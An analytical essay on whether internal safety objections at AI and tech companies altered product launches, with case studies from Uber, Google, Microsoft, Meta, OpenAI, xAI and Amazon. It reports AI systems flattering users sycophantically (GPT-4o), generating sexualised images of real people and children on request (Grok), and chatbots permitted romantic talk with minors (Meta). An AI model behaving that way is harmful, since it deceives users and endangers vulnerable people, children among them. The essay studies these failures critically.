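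Microsoft had already built its product, which could imitate a voice from a short recording. Its reviewers debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith before allowing a full release in February 2021. Customers had to show that the speaker had consented, and trained staff had to approve purchases. In 2023 Microsoft announced a version that needed only about a minute of speech, again with restricted access and recorded consent. The safeguards largely remain in place, but the tool is now easier to abuse.

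The fourth decision came from IBM's AI ethics board, a group of about 20 department leaders. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. The board declined because manual checks would do the job with less intrusion. IBM later announced that it was giving up its facial-recognition service. In 2023, however, The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had a contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition and that the work did not involve mass surveillance.

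The two projects that were refused outright were both client requests for systems the company had not yet built. Microsoft restricted a finished product of its own but still sold it, and Google blocked new emotion services but left its older one in place. These are only four cases, but they fit what interviewees said about late objections. Turning down a client loses a possible sale, and stopping a finished product also wastes colleagues' work.

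The cases are weaker evidence of what lower-ranking employees can achieve by objecting. Reuters traced the decisions to panels of executives and other leaders, and did not describe any that began with a junior employee's objection. The main sources were the companies' ethics chiefs, who had an incentive to choose examples in which their panels had been firm. Still, some engineers on Google's panels could vote on whether a project went ahead, which few of the interviewed practitioners could ever do.

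### How reviews lose force

A company can keep its review process while cutting the staff who make it useful. In *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023), Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Microsoft had dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team during company-wide cuts of 10,000 jobs. The team, which helped designers and engineers apply the Office of Responsible AI's rules, had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. A vice-president told the team in 2022 that the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Scott also helps lead the council above Microsoft's reviewers.

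Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the central office. The sensitive-uses review survived, and its caseload has grown. But the team that closed had worked with designers early, when changes are easiest to make.

Staff can also go around a review. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The tests took place in 2022, but the public did not learn about them until Kokotajlo disclosed them more than a year later.

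The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. According to employees, leaders planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team responsible for the tests agreed that the schedule had been intense, but denied that the team had skimped on the tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, although it recognised that the launch had been stressful.

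In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

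OpenAI's answer is plausible for abilities that an automated test can measure. A computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight about making pathogens, and repeat them after every change. The answer is less convincing for faults nobody has thought of yet, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can write a test for it. The Preparedness Framework requires testing but sets no minimum time for it, so OpenAI can shorten the work without breaking its own rules. A tester who has three strange conversations with a model on the last day of testing may not have time to find out whether they were flukes.

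Competition can weaken the standard. If another company releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These are real limits, but a reviewer who wanted to hold a model back would have to make that case while the rival's system was already on sale.

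Meta went further with the automated risk reviews that Allyn and Bond described. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for those roles. It said that moving from individual manual reviews to a more consistent process had made the results more accurate and reliable. The European Union is a partial exception, because Meta's Irish headquarters kept responsibility for overseeing products and user data there.

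A serious argument for Meta's approach is that software applies the same rule to every launch, unaffected by fatigue or persuasive product managers. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, but that humans should check the results.

In an example with invented numbers, a company has 1,000 launches a year, 50 of them harmful, and its reviewers have 2,000 hours. If they spend two hours on each launch, they might catch 60% of the harmful ones, or 30. If a questionnaire instead selects 100 launches for human review, the reviewers can spend 20 hours on each and might catch 90% of the harmful ones they see. They would then catch 36 if the questionnaire selected 40 of the 50 harmful launches, but only 27 if it selected 30. At these rates, automation helps only if reviewers still see more than two-thirds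 of the harmful launches, or if the software catches enough of the rest.

The product team fills in the questionnaire, so if it honestly misjudges a harmful launch, that launch could end up among the other 900, where no reviewer would see it.

### Auditors and safety teams under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised further internal checks on advanced AI in an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and those involved called it "morally binding", according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

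Under deadlines announced in December, each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up a team to monitor the safety of its models and to engage an outside auditor, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each is also to announce by that day how it will introduce technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

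None of these duties gives a tester or an engineer the power to stop a launch. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves." The new team must monitor safety, but the company could still release a model the team considered unsafe. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the company chooses the auditor and that the audit has no deadline. A launch could therefore go ahead during an audit. The board committee will check whether the company is keeping to the accord, not approve each release.

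The minimum standards could still help junior staff indirectly. If a standard were written down, a tester would only have to show that the model fell short of it. The ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study often had no written standard. An auditor might also ask staff about concerns they had dropped, and learn about problems that never reached the executives.

This would work better for some faults than for others. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and to ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." A tester would probably have a standard to cite against an agent that broke into a company's network, but probably not against a clingy companion bot. The companies could go further and let their new safety teams withhold approval for a release, but the accord doesn't require it.

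## Cases in which staff raised concerns and the product shipped

To stop a release, a practitioner without the authority to withhold approval has to persuade someone who has it. In the six cases below, someone inside a company raised a concern, and the company released the product or kept it running anyway. Sometimes a decision-maker understood the objection and rejected it. In other cases the objection was too vague to act on, or it never reached anyone with authority over the product.

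### Uber's self-driving cars

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, wrote in an email that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February," according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He blamed both the technology and the operators who sat in the test cars to take over when it failed, some of whom he thought lacked proper training or vetting. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting a second person back in each car. Uber had cut the crew from two to one the previous autumn.

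Miller sent the email to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, and to six other executives and lawyers, according to Alphr's *Uber aware cars were “routinely in accidents” just days before fatal accident*. No public record shows that any of them decided to reject his advice. The cars kept driving because nobody had to approve each day's testing. Miller left Uber the same month.

Five days after the email, an Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The operator was looking at her phone, and the Board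 gave her inattention as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency.

Miller's proposal for a second operator addressed the first operator's inattention, though he had not predicted the software fault. A second person might have watched the road, or made it awkward for the first to watch a phone. Five days was little time to hire and train more operators, but Uber could have paused testing within a day, as it did after the crash.

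The evidence that Miller warned his superiors is good. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information, a technology news site, published his email and checked its claims with current and former employees. Miller wrote the email before the crash, so hindsight could not have influenced it. But it gives only his side, and an executive may have started checking his claims that week. When the email became public in December 2018, Uber said it would return to the road only after making safety improvements. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

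### Google's Bard

In early 2023, Google employees tested Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT, and found that it often made things up. Its advice on landing a plane or scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death," according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. In February, an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 colleagues saw the message, and many agreed. Most of them presumably had no say in the launch, and with so many readers, each could reasonably assume that someone senior had seen it too.

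The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had recommended against releasing Bard. Their director, Jen Gennai, reportedly removed that recommendation from their risk assessment and played down the dangers. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to proceed, because Google considered Bard an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed additional risks.

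Bloomberg reported later that month that Gennai had overruled the assessment. She answered that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

Gennai's account and the reviewers' complaint are partly compatible. Senior leaders could have received a longer list of risks than the reviewers wrote without learning that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. An executive who reads a list of risks may assume that the people who wrote it consider the risks manageable.

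Google was rushing to compete with ChatGPT, and its ethics staff had little formal power to slow it down. Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat* reports that two employees told Bloomberg ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside sensitive areas such as biometrics. Bloomberg also reported that Gennai told colleagues a product might launch with a fairness score of 80% or 85%, although child safety required 100%.

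Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in March 2023, with a notice that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. The company told The New York Times that it had chosen a limited experiment because of the internal debate, so the objections may have changed the launch without stopping it. No public report has connected Bard's advice on diving or flying to an injury.

Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and saw screenshots of internal messages, according to a summary on Finimize. This is strong evidence that many employees objected, but weaker evidence about the meeting where leaders approved the launch, because none of them has described it in detail. In a general reply quoted by 9to5Google, Google said it was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles.

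### Microsoft's Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time and reported what he found from December 2023 onwards. He did not work on the product, which was built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He later told CNBC that the prompt "car accident" could produce images of sexualised women beside wrecked cars, and that other prompts produced teenagers with assault rifles or demonic scenes about abortion.

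Jones reported problems to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When he got no satisfactory answer, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw DALL-E 3. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down, and he did. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission. By then he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, or at least to add warnings and stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone.

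It is unclear who at Microsoft decided to keep the product available. Jones told CNBC that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and was dealing only with the worst problems. If so, the team may have understood his concern but ranked it below hundreds of others.

Two days after publishing its story, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts, including "pro choice" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. The tool also no longer produced images of teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles. But "car accident" still returned blood and disfigured faces. Blocking a phrase is quick, but the model can still make the same picture from different words.

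The timing suggests that publicity led Microsoft to add the blocks within two days, after three months of internal reports had not, although Microsoft may already have been preparing them. CNBC could also reproduce Jones's images because the product was on sale. Outsiders could not have checked the warnings at Google or Uber so easily.

Microsoft said it had robust internal reporting channels and appreciated employees' efforts to test its technology. OpenAI said it had investigated the technique in Jones's first report and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. OpenAI may well be right about a deliberate attempt to get past the filters, but its response doesn't address Jones's complaint that ordinary prompts produced disturbing pictures.

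### Meta's AI companions and minors

Meta offers chatbots with invented personalities on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Safety staff warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual interactions, according to internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit and Reuters described in January 2026. In early 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected in writing to a proposal to let adults create romantic companions that posed as under-18s. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked in an email whether Meta wanted its products to be known for sexual role play, and predicted a backlash.

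The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have accepted only some of this advice. According to the documents, he wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating under-18 characters for romance. But he also wanted less restrictive rules than his staff had proposed, which he presented as a matter of choice and avoiding censorship. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off," but that the leaders of the generative AI group resisted, "stating Mark's decision," according to Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. This is a secondhand account of Zuckerberg's decision, so it is weaker evidence than an order from him would be.

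In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for chatbot behaviour, which allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and so had Meta's chief ethicist. The staff who objected were therefore at odds with colleagues whose job was to review such rules, as well as with the chief executive. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous and removed them.

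At the end of August, Meta said it would train its bots to avoid conversations with minors that simulate sexual attraction (*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*). In September, Senator Ed Markey wrote to Zuckerberg asking Meta to bar minors from its chatbots, a request he said he had also made in 2023 (Markey, 2025). Meta announced parental controls for AI characters in October 2025, about 19 months after the message that said Zuckerberg had rejected them. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version.

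Meta announced parental controls only after a leak, public anger and a senator's letter, though staff had asked for them well before. The earlier requests may still have been useful, because a company that has discussed a safeguard for two years can probably build it faster when executives change their minds.

The exhibits are internal messages from the time of the dispute, which makes them better evidence than interviews about it. However, the state is suing Meta and chose which messages to file. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the state relied on selective information and gave an inaccurate picture. Stone also pointed out that even these messages show Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs be kept from younger users. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental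 controls for AI chatbots* reports that he opposed explicit conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best publicly documented of these launches, because the company explained its decision and Hill and Valentino-DeVries later interviewed people who had worked on the product.

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Of these, a version that staff called HH did best in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the product team treated the rate at which people returned as an important measure of success.

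The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it seemed wrong. The bot pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

According to OpenAI's post-mortem, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on tests, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

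The two accounts imply different failures. If testers said only that the model felt slightly off, an executive had nothing specific to check. If they said that it flattered people, someone could have tested this in an afternoon by giving it terrible business plans and counting how many it praised. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed flattery on Slack but its formal feedback was about style. OpenAI and the testers each have a reason to remember the warning in their own favor. The Slack messages would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

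OpenAI does not say who decided to launch the update. It says the update had done well in evaluations and user tests, and the company had to choose whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." OpenAI says it launched the update because users had liked the model.

OpenAI's tests were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. The new training signal from users' ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then ran A/B tests that relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will usually do well in a test of whether people approve of it, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic. The offline evaluations, which OpenAI ran without live users, did not measure sycophancy. The expert testers were the only people in the process judging the model by a different standard,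 and OpenAI gave their view less weight than the test results.

A written rule also supported the staff who raised concerns. As Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* points out, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. But OpenAI had no test to show whether a model broke that rule. It had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A test was possible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

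Users complained as soon as OpenAI released the update. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the bot replied that it "has potential." By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. The full rollback then took about 24 hours.

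The harm from HH is difficult to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. But HH was the default for only a few days. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, died two weeks before the company released HH.

If OpenAI had taken its testers' advice, it would have kept GG, the late March version that it later restored. That would have spared users a few days of the worse version, but Sam Altman considered GG too sycophantic as well. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Testers who compare each candidate only with the version before it can gradually come to accept faults, as Vaughan described.

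OpenAI's admission that it overrode its testers is credible because the admission embarrassed the company. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. The company mentioned them only in a longer post-mortem a few days later.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour problems extended to "qualitative signals," which would give testers like those who doubted HH much more influence.

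OpenAI added tests for later launches. Its safety report for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Common Sense Media, which advises parents about technology, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

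These tests can stop the next model that flatters people, but the promise also covered faults that nobody has learned to measure. There is no public example of OpenAI holding back a release because testers felt uneasy while the metrics looked good. The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns, which shows that it is willing to stop a major model. That decision doesn't show whether a tester's impression played any part. If OpenAI delayed a small update because testers were uneasy, the public might never learn of it.

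Meanwhile, OpenAI faced commercial pressure to make ChatGPT friendlier. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Within days OpenAI let paying customers return to GPT-4o, and it kept that model in ChatGPT until February 2026. In October 2025 Nick Turley told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and Altman announced that customers would be able to choose a friendlier personality. A tester who thought the friendlier bot was too clingy would have been objecting to something the chief executive had already promised.

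### xAI's Grok

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added the image editor of its chatbot, Grok, to the social network X, which let anyone with an account alter photographs that strangers had posted. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) cites two people who said that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters typically found child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, so they would not automatically catch a picture that Grok had just made.

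X and xAI had merged earlier in 2025, but X's safety staff had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. xAI's AI safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of the year. Three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December, just before the launch, that they were leaving.

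From spring 2025 onwards, one person who worked with the image generator often came across requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Siddiqui and colleagues do not report whether this person told a manager. Workers who labelled training material had instructions to flag and isolate sexual content involving minors, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire*. Those flags kept the material out of later training, but the people planning a launch would not learn from them alone what Grok could do.

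Musk had a strong influence on Grok's direction. He spent much of 2025 at xAI's offices and promoted a measure called "user active seconds," which tracked how long people talked to the bot. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out*, an insider said Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on explicit content. This makes it plausible that he would have rejected the safety teams' warnings, but no public document shows that he received them.

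From late December, users sent Grok a large number of requests to undress women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Average daily downloads of Grok's app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December.

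xAI first limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app. xAI then began hiring more safety staff. Canada's privacy commissioner later concluded that the company had failed to put appropriate safeguards in place "from the outset," according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

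Musk, xAI and X did not answer The Washington Post's questions about the warnings. Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked underage images made by Grok, and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, X's safety team said that users had deliberately got around the safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Some users surely did, but if the worker's estimate of 90% is roughly right, most would not have needed to. The states also allege that the companies deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The courts have not ruled on this.

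The account of the warnings relies largely on two former insiders whose messages are not public. This makes it weaker evidence than Miller's email or Meta's court exhibits, although Siddiqui and colleagues also obtained documents and spoke to more than half a dozen former employees.

In a separate dispute, former xAI engineer Devin Kim has since claimed in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained about Grok's safety, and that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give company leaders a presentation on the subject. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored this. Former employees, however, told The Washington Post that much of the pressure for permissive content came from Musk. Kim's claims are only allegations, and he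 left three months before the image editor reached X, so his case does not show that anyone warned about that feature. If his claims are true, though, colleagues who heard about his dismissal had good reason to keep quiet about their own doubts.

### Overruled, vague and unescalated concerns

The cases call for different remedies, and a company that applies the wrong one may not get any safer:

| What happened to the concern | Clearest example | What might have helped |
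| --- | --- | --- |
| A decision-maker overruled it | Parental controls at Meta | Giving the objector sign-off authority |
| It got no known answer | Miller's email at Uber | Pausing tests until someone replies |
| It was too vague to act on | GPT-4o, in OpenAI's version | Time to turn the unease into a test |
| It may never have left the team | The worker who saw Grok undress people | A route from labelling staff to those who approve releases |

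A new reporting channel would have done little for Meta's staff, because the leaders they needed to convince already knew what the staff wanted. It might have been very useful to X's safety teams, who did not know whom to tell about their concerns.

Concerns that never left the team are probably much more common than these cases suggest, because they seldom leave a document for reporters or lawyers to find.

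Warnings also look clearer after a disaster than before it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew an event's outcome overestimated how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. Readers today know which sentences in Miller's email mattered, but his managers had other emails to read that week, some of which probably warned of problems that never occurred.

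It can be hard to judge a warning in advance. Suppose a company prepares 100 chatbot updates, of which 10 are seriously flawed. Expert testers feel uneasy about 8 of the flawed updates and 27 of the sound ones, and they raise a warning each time. Only 8 of the 35 warnings (23%) are right. Ignoring a warning will usually do no harm, so an executive who does so may conclude from experience that testers worry too much.

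Ignoring the testers could still be a mistake. If the company delays every update that makes them uneasy, it accepts 35 delays and avoids 8 bad releases. This is worthwhile if a bad release does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a delay. For a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in April 2025, a bad release could easily do far more harm than that. The delays would not be worthwhile for a small product that the company can repair within an hour.

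Judging a decision by what the warning asked for and what the company stood to lose by heeding it is therefore fairer than judging it by what happened later. OpenAI's testers gave a reason to delay an update whose main benefits could have waited a few weeks. The Google employee who begged the company not to launch Bard was asking for more, since Google believed it was losing ground to ChatGPT every month. Miller wanted a second person in each test car. Uber could evidently afford this, because it had paid for two operators until the previous autumn and did so again when it resumed testing after the crash.

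## Cases in which a release was stopped, delayed or changed

When a company drops a product that its own staff criticised, the reason may be the criticism, but it may also be cost, poor performance, legal risk, bad press or worried investors. The criticism made the difference only if the company would have decided otherwise without it. We can't observe that directly, but the order of events gives some clues. If managers knew about an objection for a year and stopped only when the product failed for another reason, the objection probably wasn't enough by itself. If they later release the product although the objection still applies, it was at most part of the reason they held back.

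### Amazon's hiring tool

In 2014 Amazon began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project from the accounts of five people familiar with it. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, made 500 models for different jobs and locations. The team taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from ten years of past résumés, most of which came from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

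Amazon's own specialists found the bias, and the company knew about it by 2015. The team edited the models to treat those terms neutrally but could not rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Bias against women was probably not the deciding reason Amazon dropped its hiring tool, although this looks like a case of engineers catching a harmful product in time. Amazon kept the project going for at least a year after learning of the bias. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. (A model can consistently penalise one word and still be unable to tell a good programmer from a bad one.) Such a tool is useless even to an employer who doesn't care about bias. Dastin's sources said that executives lost hope for the project, and they might well have done so even if it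 had treated men and women alike.

The case would have been a harder test if the tool had picked good programmers while discriminating against women, because Amazon would then have had to decide whether to give up something that worked.

The engineers' discovery may still have had smaller effects. Recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them, according to Dastin's sources. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. Dastin does not report why the recruiters were cautious, but if the bias was the reason, the discovery protected some applicants. The clearest sign that the discovery had an effect is that Amazon focused on diversity when it later formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again.

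The engineers found a fault and tried to fix it. Dastin does not describe any of them asking Amazon to stop, so calling them dissenters would also be an exaggeration.

### Google's early chatbots

At Google, the people who built the LaMDA chatbot pressed to release it. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, started it as a side project around 2018. The team first called it Meena and renamed it LaMDA after Noam Shazeer, a longtime Google engineer, joined. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal article republished by Fox Business, describes how executives repeatedly turned the two men down when they asked to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant and later to offer a public demonstration.

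Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said that leaders rejected even a limited release because it did not meet Google's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews, which had barred wider releases for various reasons. The practitioners who objected to this deployment decision wanted less caution, and leaders overruled them.

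Other employees were worried about chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn one called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. But no public account connects those employees' worries to the executives' refusals. Current and former employees told the Journal that the executives had their own fears, about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Such errors could hurt Google more than a start-up, because people rely on Google for accurate results.

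Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, also makes it harder to believe that the company was cautious because it listened to critics. Gebru said that Google fired her in late 2020 for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complaining about it to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. About six months later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed recorded LaMDA conversations at the company's annual conference.

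Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, may have delayed a release of the chatbot LaMDA by claiming that it was sentient. He said Google had considered releasing a version at its conference in May 2022, but decided against it after his claim caused controversy inside the company. Google said his concerns lacked merit, and fired him after he published conversations with LaMDA. Lemoine is the only source for the account of the delay, and he has an interest in believing it. If he is right, his claim worked because it embarrassed Google, whether or not it was correct. Google released a limited version to consumers that August.

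OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in February 2023 Google announced Bard, based partly on LaMDA. Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that with so much excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google launched Bard even though two reviewers had recommended against it.

2020 and 2023 are not perfectly comparable, because Google had made the chatbot safer and more accurate by 2023, though staff could still show that it gave dangerous advice. The largest change was that Google now had a serious rival and stood to lose more by waiting. Safety concerns seem to have been enough to hold the chatbot back before then, but not afterwards.

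By then another company had released a similar product. Pichai had personally asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay, but they left Google in late 2021 and founded Character.AI. In 2022 it released chatbots that played characters, from Socrates to a psychologist. Futurism's *On Deaf Ears* reports allegations that teenagers who used the chatbots intensively suffered extreme emotional damage, physical harm and death.

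In Hirschman's theory, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, but at Google the people who left were those who most wanted to launch. Their departure may have made Google more cautious for a while, but it also let them work at a company where Google's reviewers had no say.

In 2024 both Character.AI founders returned to Google under a licensing deal, as MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal* reports. The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that they brought 30 researchers from a company of about 130, and that Character.AI's investors received roughly two and a half times the price of their shares at its last funding round. Engineers elsewhere could reasonably conclude that leaving to launch a product their employer has blocked pays well.

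Google's refusal may still have prevented harm. An unreliable chatbot reached far fewer people at first through Character.AI than it would have through Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users in 2020. But hours of conversation with an invented friend may be riskier for a lonely teenager than asking an assistant for the weather. The refusal also may or may not have led to Character.AI's creation. The two men told colleagues that they left out of frustration, but engineers with their skills had many other reasons to start a company in 2021.

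### OpenAI's adult mode

Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. He replied to critics of the plan that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI planned to launch the feature that December, delayed it twice, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

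Staff worried that sexual chatbots could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and expose minors to explicit material. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being opposed the plan unanimously, and one member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The employees remain anonymous, and the published accounts give little detail about how they raised their objections or with whom.

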